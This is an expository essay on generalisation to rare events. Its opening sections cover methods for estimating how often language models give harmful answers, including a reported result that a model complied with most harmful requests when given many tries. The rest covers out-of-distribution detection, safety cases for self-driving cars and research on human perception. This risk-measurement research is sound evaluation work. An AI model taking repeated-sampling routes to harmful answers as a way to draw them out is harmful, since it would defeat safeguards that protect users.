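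Parulekar and Liu (2026) question that ranking in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted with the true probabilities, which nobody would have in real use. Parulekar and Liu also find that the independence assumption tends to make the recombination method overestimate the probability of the rarest events.

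They propose multilevel splitting, which approaches a rare event in stages. If one run in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the probability of reaching the sixth is 10⁻⁶. At each stage, the program discards the runs that fell short and continues from copies of the others. The method therefore only has to estimate probabilities of about one in ten, and it doesn't assume that the tail has a particular shape. But it needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure, and this version also relies on a fitted model of the network's internal states. When over- and underestimates counted equally, splitting beat recombination on two of the three small models and was nearly level with it on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

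Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to forecast harmful answers from larger models. For each query in a test set, they measured the probability *p* that the model would give a particular harmful answer. This contains more information than a single refusal, because two queries that a model refuses today may have very different chances of succeeding tomorrow. The researchers then took these steps:

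1. They converted each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
2. They took the ten highest scores and plotted them against the logarithm of how rare such a score was in the test set.
3. They fitted a straight line and extended it to the rarer queries that a larger deployment would include.

Suppose the most dangerous query in 10 has a *p* of 10⁻⁸ and the most dangerous in 100 has a *p* of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and if the plot continues in a straight line, it will halve again with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The most dangerous query would then have a *p* of 10⁻² in 1,000 queries, 0.1 in 10,000, and about 0.3 in 100,000. A test of 100 queries could therefore give warning of a serious problem even if it contained no example of one.

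The table shows the typical factor by which the forecasts missed, calculated from the average errors that Jones and colleagues report. The alternative method fitted one bell-shaped distribution to all the scores. The last two rows are for test sets of 1,000 queries.

| Forecast | Fitted to the ten highest scores | Fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the most dangerous query | 50 | 250 |
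| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 | 320 |

Fitting the tail alone was clearly better. It also underestimated the most dangerous query only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the alternative. But its average error was still large, at a factor of 50, and the errors varied widely. The researchers say 72 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

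These forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and the later queries came from the same source as the earlier ones. If people who want harmful answers adapt their queries to the model, as they may, the line no longer applies. The same problem would arise in driving if a fleet moved to a new city.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches, using importance sampling to measure the probability for each query and extreme value theory to forecast the risk from new queries. With a version of the model that gave harmful answers more often, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. One of their tests shows why such methods are needed. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests on a single try, but to 74 per cent at least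 once in 10,000 tries. Harmless changes of wording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If driving networks are similarly sensitive, a precise failure probability for one staged low-loader may be a poor guide to the same low-loader seen from a slightly different angle.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A car might not need a correct response to every strange object if it could detect that something was strange and do something safe, such as slowing down or asking for help. Engineers would then have to trust that a detector would flag a turbine blade and that the fallback action would be safe, instead of having to predict how the driving network would respond to the blade.

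Most detectors calculate a score for each input and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The score may be the network's confidence in its answer, the distance between the input and the nearest training examples in the network's internal representation, or the disagreement between several copies of the network. Confidence takes the least computation, but Condurache points out in *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning* that learned systems often fail while reporting high confidence. For example, a network may be almost certain that a low-loader is a lorry because the two look very similar.

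Another kind of detector uses a model of how probable each input is, but Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that this can fail badly. Their models were trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, yet assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data.

Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that, in general, a learner trained only on familiar cases cannot be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best available detector for every possible set of unfamiliar cases. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar cases can share the same features. In the road debris example, a sheet of cardboard and a slab of ice are both flat, still and pale, so a detector that receives only those three features cannot tell them apart.

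Removing the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough, because a learner with a limited class of rules may be unable to draw the right boundary for every kind of unfamiliar case. But detection is learnable if there are finitely many possible inputs, familiar and unfamiliar ones never coincide, and the class of rules is rich enough. With eight kinds of debris, the learner can keep a list of the kinds it has seen and flag the others. This doesn't work for camera images, because almost every image is new. A practical detector has to ignore most differences between images and react to the few that matter, so it needs an inductive bias about which those are.

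False alarms are the other difficulty. Researchers commonly report how many unfamiliar inputs a detector catches when it lets 95 per cent of familiar ones through. Suppose a fleet meets 10 million stopped vehicles, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Without a detector, its cars would hit one in ten of the unfamiliar ones, and with one, one in 1,000 needless stops would cause a crash. The table compares the 95 per cent threshold with a much stricter one.

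| Share of familiar vehicles that trigger an alarm | Unfamiliar vehicles caught | False alarms | Crashes prevented | Crashes caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 500,000 | 9.5 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 9 | 1 |

Only the second detector makes the fleet safer. A good result at the 95 per cent threshold is therefore weak evidence that a detector is usable on the road, where the false-alarm rate has to be hundreds of times lower. A gentler fallback, such as easing off the accelerator, would cause fewer crashes but might leave too little room to stop.

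The fallback also has to suit the situation. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop, so an alarm 50 metres from an obstacle comes too late. Stopping is also a poor fallback in a fast lane, or when one event affects many cars at once, as the San Francisco power cut did.

Testing a detector of unfamiliar objects raises a version of Hume's circle. If the detector catches 29 out of 29 randomly chosen unfamiliar objects, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least nine in ten of all such objects. But they can't randomly sample objects no one has thought of, so they have to assume that the ones they did think of are a fair guide to the rest.

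Condurache mentions checks that do not rely on examples of strange objects. A program can test whether the network's answer violates a physical law, or whether the answer changes when the image is altered in a way that should not affect it. The hand-written rule that treats any large, solid lidar reflection as an obstacle also does not rely on such examples, but it still depends on the sensor detecting the object.

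### Proof under stated assumptions

Hand-written rules about braking are simple enough to support a mathematical proof. Suppose a car travels at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to react and can slow down by at least *b* metres per second every second. It covers *vt* metres before braking and *v*²/2*b* metres while braking. A car that always keeps at least

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*b*

metres of clear road ahead therefore cannot hit a stationary object in its lane. At 25 metres per second (56 mph), with a reaction time of half a second and *b* = 6, the distance is about 65 metres.

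This conclusion is deductive, so it needs no driving record and covers every stationary object, including kinds nobody has ever seen. But it applies to an actual car only if the brakes provide the assumed deceleration and the sensors correctly detect where the clear road ends. If the road is wet and *b* is really 3, the car will still be moving at about 18 metres per second (40 mph) when it reaches the object.

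The low-loader makes the second assumption false. Suppose its blade extends 5 metres behind the body, and the network reports the position of the rear of the body. The car follows the rule exactly and plans to stop 2 metres short of the reported position. It reaches the tip of the blade 3 metres before its planned stopping point, still moving at 6 metres per second (13 mph). The proof is valid, but it assumes that the network reports the rear of every vehicle correctly. That is an inductive claim, and data from a million ordinary vehicles did not establish it.

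Traffic requires further assumptions about what other people will do. When the vehicle ahead is moving at speed *u* and can brake no harder than *B*, the car may follow more closely, because the other vehicle also needs some distance to stop:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*.

If both travel at 25 metres per second and *B* is 8, the required gap falls from 65 metres to about 26. But if the vehicle ahead hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the car will run into it at nearly 22 metres per second (48 mph). Always leaving 65 metres would allow for this, but in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap. A car whose safety proof assumes almost nothing about other people may therefore hardly be able to drive among them.

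Researchers have combined rules of this kind with learned drivers. Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, used a hand-written minimum gap and a learned module that predicted near misses. A review, *Graph Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision-Making Technology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a system that used formal verification to block unsafe actions and drove with "nearly no collision". A proof holds without exception within its assumptions, so any collision that did occur must have involved something outside them.

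*Safe Decision Controller for Autonomous Driving Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* explicitly assumes an accurate model of the car's surroundings, from which the researchers build a monitor. If the learned driver proposes an action that violates a safety property, the monitor substitutes one that satisfies it. The guarantee therefore applies to the modelled surroundings, and evidence that the model is accurate has to come from observation.

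Engineers can sometimes prove that small changes to an image will not alter the perception network's answer. To prove that the network always recognises a low-loader, they would first need a mathematical definition of which images contain one. Nobody can write that definition, which is why they use a learned network.

### Independent checkers and restricted domains

A monitor can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the main software proposes a dangerous action once in 10,000 encounters, and a separate checker misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through once in 10 million encounters. Engineers could support each component's figure with thousands or tens of thousands of trials, whereas testing the whole system directly would take about 30 million.

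The saving depends entirely on the checker failing independently of the main software. Suppose one in ten of the main software's dangerous actions happens because the perception network has missed an object, and the checker uses the same network. The checker will then miss these cases too, and a dangerous action will get through once in 100,000 encounters, 100 times as often as the engineers calculated. A checker with its own lidar processing would be better, but fog or dirt might affect both systems. Engineers would also have to demonstrate that the two fail independently, which Butler and Finelli found difficult for separately written programs.

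Restricting the operating domain works well for conditions the company can check in advance, such as the type of road, as when Waymo withdrew from freeways. It is less reliable for conditions the car must recognise as they arise, such as fog or a flood, because the detector has to work in the very conditions the restriction was meant to avoid. No practical restriction excludes overhanging loads, which can appear on any road that lorries use.

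### Safety cases

Engineers combine all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles that Koopman helped write, requires a safety case but lets developers choose their methods. ISO 21448, an international standard, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when working sensors and software misinterpret a scene. Developers who follow it sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and try to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous ones.

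Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. A case in their notation consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. Engineers start from a broad claim, such as "the car stops for any solid object in its path", and break it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. In this example, the narrower claims might be that the sensors register the object, the software reports it, the planner responds in time and the brakes work.

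The notation separates deductive steps, such as calculating a stopping distance, from inductive ones. A step called substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. Engineers could use it to move from the simulated car to the real one, or from last month's software to this month's. Each substitution needs a side claim that the two things are equivalent in the relevant respects. Together, these side claims make up the uniformity assumption, and people can examine them one at a time.

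Engineers using the templates are also meant to record reasons why the argument might fail, which Bloomfield and colleagues call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a test in which the car hit an overhanging pole. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, engineers might doubt that the software keeps the lidar reflections from a turbine blade, which they could check by playing recorded reflections through it.

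It is harder to say how much confidence remains after engineers have answered every defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating this confidence a research topic and expect engineers to rely on qualitative judgement in many cases. A rough calculation shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose engineers prove that a car fails at most once in a billion miles if their assumptions hold. They are 99 per cent sure of the assumptions and think the car would fail once in 100,000 miles if they were false. The expected failure rate is then about 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 10 million miles, which is 100 times the proven figure. A stronger proof would barely change this rate, but better evidence for the assumptions could reduce it a great deal.

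One example of a defeater that Bloomfield and colleagues give is that the case has left out certain hazards. Engineers can review their analysis, invite outsiders to attack it and search a simulator for failures, but none of this gives them a random sample of the hazards they have overlooked. The Good–Turing method estimates the share of failures that come from new kinds of hazard, but it needs a record of failures on the road.

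## How human perception generalises from limited experience

A learner may pass a driving test after only about a thousand miles of driving, and may then drive on almost any road in any weather without a written safety case. One reason to expect them to cope is that they have had nearly 100,000 waking hours of practice at seeing. When a new driver brakes for a strange object, they rely largely on abilities that developed before the first lesson, some of them probably before birth.

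### Seeing as inference

The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, receives a flat image that infinitely many three-dimensional scenes could produce. An object of width *w* at distance *d* fills an angle of about *w*/*d* radians, so a car 1.8 metres wide at 60 metres fills the same angle as a toy 18 centimetres wide at 6 metres.

The low-loader can also be ambiguous in this way. Suppose a driver is directly behind it and the turbine blade points straight at their eyes. The tip of the blade is half a metre across and 20 metres away, so it spans an angle of 0.025 radians. A flat disc 62.5 centimetres across, painted on the back of the low-loader 25 metres away, would span the same angle. The driver can't tell from the outline alone which of the two is ahead.

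The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued in his *Treatise on Physiological Optics*, completed in 1867, that people resolve such ambiguities by unconscious inference, seeing whatever would normally cause the stimulation their eyes receive. If you press gently on the outer corner of a closed eye, a patch of light appears on the side near your nose, because light that reaches that part of the retina normally comes from that side. The patch remains even when you remember that your finger is causing it. Like Hume's habit, this inference depends on what has usually been the case and reaches its conclusion before any argument for it.

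Many researchers now express the idea with Bayes' rule:

*P*(scene | image) = *P*(image | scene) × *P*(scene) ÷ *P*(image).

The left side is the probability of a scene given the image. *P*(image | scene) is the probability that the scene would produce the image, and *P*(scene), the prior, is how probable the scene was beforehand. In their review of this research, Seriès and Seitz treat a perceiver's expectations as priors. The "assumptions" in such theories are tendencies of the visual system that the person need not believe or even know about.

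A picture of a grey disc that is lighter at the top than at the bottom could show a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. If bumps and dents are equally common and light comes from above 90 per cent of the time, the prior probability is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for a bump lit from above and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for a dent lit from below. Both would produce the image, and the other two combinations would produce a disc that is lighter at the bottom. The probability of a bump given the image is therefore 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. Most people do see a bump, and they see a dent if they turn the picture upside down.

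Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis objected in 2012 that Bayesian psychologists can fit almost any behaviour by choosing a suitable prior after the fact. The objection is weaker if researchers can change a prior in one task and find the change in another. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) did this in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, using shaded shapes that people could see as bulging or hollow. During training, people also touched the shapes, and what they felt was consistent with light from a different direction. Afterwards, they judged shape from shading as if the light came from closer to that direction. The shift carried over to a different task, so they had not merely memorised which pictures went with which shapes. Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, found that visual feedback without touch can also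 change the prior.

The American psychologist James Gibson rejected the whole idea that seeing requires inference. In his view, the ambiguity comes from the laboratory, where people look at still pictures or through peepholes. Ordinary observers move, and the changing pattern of light at their eyes contains far more information than one image. His followers' best example concerns driving. In 1976 David Lee showed that an observer approaching an object at constant speed can get the time to contact without knowing the object's size, its distance or the speed:

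time to contact = angle the object fills ÷ rate at which that angle grows.

If the driver behind the low-loader is closing on it at 5 metres per second, the tip of the blade is 4 seconds away and the painted disc would be 5 seconds away. At that moment the blade's image is therefore growing by 25 per cent a second, and the disc's would be growing by 20 per cent, so a moving driver could in principle tell them apart.

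Gibson was right that much of the ambiguity disappears when people move. But the formula for time to contact assumes a rigid object and a steady approach, since the image of an inflating balloon grows even if the balloon comes no closer. Gibson would call rigidity a regular feature of the environment, while a Bayesian would call it an assumption that is usually true. The two descriptions lead to similar expectations in good light at close range. They differ more when the evidence is poor, as in a brief glimpse or at a great distance. The Bayesian account is more useful in those cases because it describes how expectations should make up for the missing evidence.

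### What infants and chicks expect

Some of these assumptions don't come from the perceiver's own experience. Wayne Hershberger raised chickens in cages lit only from below and reported in 1970 that they still interpreted shading as if light came from above. This is strong evidence that chickens inherit the assumption. The experiment by Adams and colleagues shows that experience can change the assumption in people, but people may still inherit it and revise it later.

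Researchers cannot control how children are raised, so they study infants' perception by measuring how long they look at things. Infants get bored with a repeated display and look longer at one that seems new. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers took the block away and showed them either one complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had perceived a single rod behind the block. When the rod had stayed still, infants showed no such preference. Four-month-olds seem to treat parts that move together as belonging to one object.

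This tendency may not be present at birth. Alan Slater and colleagues found in 1990 that newborns who watch the same display look longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two pieces. Either the ability matures during the first few months or infants learn it very quickly.

Spelke and her colleagues then tested expectations about solidity. In one experiment, a ball fell behind a screen, and the researchers lifted the screen to show the ball resting either on a shelf or on the floor below. Four-month-olds looked longer when the ball appeared to have passed through the shelf. They showed no comparable increase in looking time when a ball stopped in mid-air. Spelke concluded that infants begin with a few principles, for instance that objects hold together, move on continuous paths and do not pass through one another, and later learn others, such as the effects of gravity. Other psychologists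 interpret looking times more cautiously, because infants can look longer at a display for reasons other than a violated expectation.

On either reading, people have a general notion of a solid, connected thing long before they know what a lorry is. A driver who notices the turbine blade moving with the low-loader will tend to see it as a part of the vehicle that can hit the windscreen, even if they have never seen one before. A network that learns from labelled vehicles might acquire a similar notion, but it can also learn to predict the labels without one.

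### Quine's argument at motorway speeds

The philosopher W. V. Quine used natural selection to explain why human assumptions work as well as they do. In *Natural Kinds* (1969), he took up Goodman's riddle and asked why green emeralds seem more alike to us than grue ones. He answered that people are born with a sense of similarity, without which they could not learn anything from examples. This sense is part of the human inductive bias, and Quine thought it fits the world fairly well because creatures that grouped things badly made bad predictions and tended to die before they could reproduce.

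Quine knew that the theory of evolution itself rests on induction and did not claim to have refuted Hume. He also accepted that the human sense of similarity fits nature imperfectly. Colour, for example, is one of the similarities that people find most striking, but it has little importance in physics. His argument supports the human sense of similarity only for the kinds of prediction that affected our ancestors' survival, and only as long as those predictions still depend on the same features.

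Natural selection is also less effective for rare cases. A rule of thumb in population genetics is that chance outweighs selection when a trait's advantage is smaller than about 1 in 2*N*, where *N* is the effective size of the breeding population. A common estimate of *N* for our ancestors is 10,000, which puts the limit at about one in 20,000. An inherited response that helped only against an accident that killed one person in a million would have been about as likely to spread as a useless one. But a tendency to avoid any solid object that rapidly looms larger in view protects against many dangers, so its total advantage could be well above the limit.

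Motorway driving tests whether such a tendency still works at speeds our ancestors never reached. When a vehicle of width *w* is at distance *d* and the gap is closing at speed *v*, the angle the vehicle fills in the driver's view grows at *wv*/*d*² radians per second. In the 1990s Errol Hoffmann and Rudolf Mortimer estimated that drivers can judge this growth once it exceeds about 0.003 radians per second. For a stationary vehicle 1.8 metres wide, the table compares the distance at which the growth becomes noticeable with the distance needed to stop, assuming the driver takes two seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

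| Closing speed | Growth becomes noticeable at | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (a fast run) | 55 m | 12 m |
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 95 m | 49 m |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 134 m | 135 m |

Someone running towards an obstacle has plenty of room to stop after noticing its image grow, but a driver approaching a stopped vehicle at motorway speed has none. This is because the distance at which the growth becomes noticeable increases only with the square root of speed, while braking distance increases with the square of speed. Drivers can see the vehicle from much further away, but they cannot easily tell that it has stopped unless its hazard lights are on or they have some other clue. The inherited response to a growing image therefore does generalise to motorways, but it may come too late.

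People also misjudge speed in fog, though the evidence is mixed on whether they underestimate or overestimate it. Robert Snowden and colleagues reported in 1998 that people in a driving simulator went faster as the scene became foggier. This fits a Bayesian explanation in which people expect slow movement and rely more on that expectation when the image is faint. In 2012 Paolo Pretto and colleagues pointed out that real fog hides distant things more than near ones, whereas the earlier simulation had faded everything equally. With more realistic fog, their drivers overestimated their speed and slowed down.

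People also designed motorways to suit human vision. The curves are gentle, the signs are large, and a barrier usually separates drivers from oncoming traffic. Most people can drive at 70 mph partly because roads are designed this way, so their ability to do so is weak evidence that human perception works at that speed in general.

### How rarity affects visual search

People miss a target more often when it seldom appears, even if they know what to look for. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects, similar to an X-ray image of a suitcase. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the displays did.

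Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in newly trained security officers, so it also occurs in people who search for a living. How often each kind of target appears seems to matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

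Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, looked for the same effect in licensed drivers. They showed people dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard that required an immediate response. The hazards were real and included animals, pedestrians and sudden braking. Each clip ended just before the driver of the filming car reacted. Sixteen people took part in each of the first four experiments and 32 in the last. Everyone did one session in which hazards were common and another in which they were rare.

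| Experiment | Share of clips with a hazard | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told after each clip whether they were right | 50% or 4% | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| No feedback after each clip | 50% or 4% | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| Told only about missed hazards | 50% or 4% | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| Allowed to correct their answers | 50% or 4% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Rarer hazards | 10% or 1% | 36.6% | 56.9% |

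The effect persisted in the fourth experiment, which tested whether people were pressing the "no hazard" key out of habit. In the fifth, the researchers warned half the participants about the effect and told them to avoid it, which made no significant difference. The 56.9 per cent figure is less precise than the others because each person saw only five hazards in that session.

Kosovicheva and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out what had changed. The theory separates two reasons for missing something. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell hazards from ordinary scenes, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before they answer "hazard". In the first experiment, sensitivity hardly changed when hazards became rare, but people needed more evidence. They therefore missed more hazards and raised fewer false alarms. False alarms occurred on 1.4 per cent of the ordinary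 clips, compared with 8.6 per cent when hazards were more common.

A person who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should adopt a stricter criterion when hazards are rare. Among 1,000 clips with 40 hazards, the error rates from the common-hazard session would give about 7 misses and 83 false alarms, while those from the rare-hazard session would give about 16 misses and 13 false alarms. The stricter criterion cuts total mistakes by two-thirds but more than doubles the number of missed hazards. It is better only if a miss is less than about eight times as bad as a false alarm, and on a real road a missed pedestrian is far worse than that. Training a network to minimise total errors when hazards are rare also favours a stricter criterion.

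Rarity seems to make people miss even the most dangerous hazards more often. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined the same data with ratings by 48 other drivers of how dangerous each clip was. With feedback after every clip, rarity raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of the hazards and by 12 points for the most dangerous quarter. Even the smaller increase at least doubled the miss rate. But the evidence for the most dangerous quarter comes mainly from the 16 people in the first experiment. In the other experiments, the increase for that quarter was between 4 and 12 points, which could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

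It is uncertain how much of this happens on the road. Without feedback after each clip, the effect nearly vanished in the original analysis, though Song and Wolfe found a small effect. Drivers do get some feedback, since they find out every time they brake unnecessarily. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that this feedback may gradually make drivers less willing to respond.

A third of a second is also much less than drivers usually have. If a driver misses a hazard in 39.7 per cent of glimpses and the glimpses are independent, the driver would miss it in five glimpses in a row only 1 per cent of the time. *Errors in visual search* gives this calculation some support. It found that people's misses of clearly visible targets may be almost completely random, so someone who misses a target once could easily find it on another try. Misses of faint targets were more systematic. But glimpses on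 the road are not independent if the driver's mind is elsewhere during all five. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for common or rare targets, and they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. That explanation fits the dashcam results less well, since inattention should have lowered sensitivity. However, those sessions may have given people little chance to lose attention, because they lasted only about half an hour and people had to answer every few seconds.

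The effect also counts against a simple reading of Quine. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* offers an evolutionary explanation, in which people look for rare cancers as they would look for lions in a park. Giving up early on a search for something rarely present saves effort, and selection may have favoured doing so. If so, selection has made people worse at finding a rare tumour or a rare obstacle.

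### Missing what is in plain view

People can also miss something because they are attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In one series of experiments, people watched a film of two teams and counted the passes one team made. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* reports that most of Ulric Neisser's participants counted accurately but didn't notice a woman with an umbrella walking across the court. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris repeated the experiment in 1999, using a person in a gorilla suit in some versions, and 46 per cent of their 192 observers missed the intruder.

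Expertise does not reliably protect people from missing unusual objects. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans, and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report it. The task was familiar, but most of the radiologists missed an object far outside their training distribution while looking for nodules, which they had been trained to find.

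David Strayer and colleagues had people drive in a simulator, with or without a conversation on a mobile phone, and then gave them a surprise test on the billboards they had passed. Those who had been talking recognised fewer billboards, even among those they had looked at. The experiment shows that people can look at something without noticing it, but a billboard is a poor stand-in for a pedestrian because a good driver has reason to ignore it.

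Crash investigators call a similar failure "looked but failed to see", in which a driver checks a junction, pulls out and hits a motorcycle that was in full view. *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error* describes simulator experiments in which drivers pulled out at junctions and then had to report the approaching vehicles. They failed to report motorcycles on 13 to 18 per cent of occasions, significantly more often than cars. They had looked at the motorcycles in much the same way whether or not they reported them. But when they failed to report one, they had made more head movements and waited longer after first looking at it. Some drivers may therefore have seen the motorcycle and forgotten it by the time they pulled out, which would need a remedy other than better lights.

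More experience doesn't necessarily help people notice rare cases. *Drivers' Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions* describes an earlier experiment in which people watched films of junctions and pressed a button when it seemed safe to go. Experienced drivers looked at approaching motorcycles for much less time than novices or drivers who also rode motorcycles. The proposed explanation is that the experienced drivers had learned not to expect motorcycles after years of seeing few at junctions. The riders had driven on similar roads but also had examples from riding.

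Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) argue in *Normal blindness* that all these failures have a common origin in processes that serve people well most of the time. Nobody can examine everything in view, so people use expectation to decide where to look and when to stop. This is efficient in ordinary scenes, but it saves the least effort and does the most harm on the rare occasions when something important is unexpected.

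### People and networks on distorted pictures

The most direct comparisons between human and machine vision use distorted pictures. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested people and three image networks on twelve kinds of distortion, including blur, low contrast, rotation and random noise. Each picture belonged to one of 16 everyday categories such as dog, car or chair. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then saw a burst of visual noise meant to limit further processing, and then chose a category. Most of the experiments had five or six participants, and there were almost 83,000 trials in all.

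People and networks did about equally well when the researchers changed only the colours. People did better on all the other distortions, slightly for low contrast and by a wide margin for blur, rotation and random noise. As the noise increased, people continued to spread their answers over all the categories, but one network answered "bottle" to almost everything.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on distorted pictures. The networks beat people on the distortion they were trained on but improved little on others. One network learned to recognise objects through salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. When the researchers tested it with uniform noise, which makes random pixels somewhat lighter or darker, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, about 6 per cent, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. The researchers point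 out that people who have never been in a shower of confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival, and that a self-driving car should be able to as well.

This gap narrowed quickly. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks on 17 sets of unusual images and collected more than 85,000 human trials. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) treat the narrowing as an example of how fast the field can move, but note that no network came close to people on heavily blurred images.

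Newer networks may have scored better without generalising better, because they learn from huge collections of web pictures, many of which are already blurred or noisy. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online. They tested 58 models and 19 people, who had two and a half seconds to look at each picture. The table compares the best person with the best model for each distortion. The last two columns give the accuracy of one large model, which recognised 99.8 per cent of the undistorted pictures, before and after training on these distortions.

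| Distortion | Best person and best model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture rebuilt from tiny pictures | Similar | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Picture broken into bent vertical lines | Similar | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Shifted strips and colours | Similar | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | Model far ahead | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | Model far ahead | 64.4% | 89.8% |
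| Pasted patches of other images | Model far ahead | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The results overturn the 2018 conclusion for this kind of test. People still beat every model on the most severe version of the vertical lines, but not in general. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the best model for each distortion is chosen from 58 and the best person from only 19. A car has to rely on whichever network its developers installed, rather than the best one for each distortion. A network that is almost perfect on ordinary pictures can still do very badly on a strange one, as the large model's 24.6 per cent shows.

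Equal accuracy also doesn't mean equal mistakes. Researchers measure the overlap with a number called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right about 80 per cent of the pictures, chance alone makes them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent. κ is their agreement above chance divided by the most there could be, so if they actually agree on 84 per cent, κ is 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 0.5. Li and colleagues found values between 0 and about 0.4 for people and the new models, the same range as for the models of 2021. The new models were more accurate, but their errors were no more like people's. Li and colleagues think the models probably use cues that people don't, such as the background.

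Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 data and graded each of 65 conditions by how much it reduced human accuracy. We learn little from comparing people with models on pictures that are easy for everyone, and even less on those where people are only guessing, as they were in 11 of the conditions. In the difficult but recognisable conditions, models trained on pictures and text together were the most consistently similar to people, but people's errors still overlapped more with one another's than with any model's.

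This is a reason to combine a person with a machine, since each may catch some of the other's mistakes. It also means that a second person is a less independent check than one might think. Human observers tend to fail on the same pictures. They share much of their inheritance and experience, just as retrained copies of a network share architecture and data.

### What the picture tests leave out

None of these picture tests involves driving. The pictures are still, so people can't judge time to contact from the growth of an image, and a car's lidar would have nothing to measure. Each picture contains one main object from a short list, and the categories appear about equally often. Nobody has to search a busy scene for something that appears once in a thousand hours. People did badly at that kind of search in the experiments on rarity. Unlike tired commuters, the participants in *LAION-C* were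 students in a dark, quiet room with a cash bonus for good performance.

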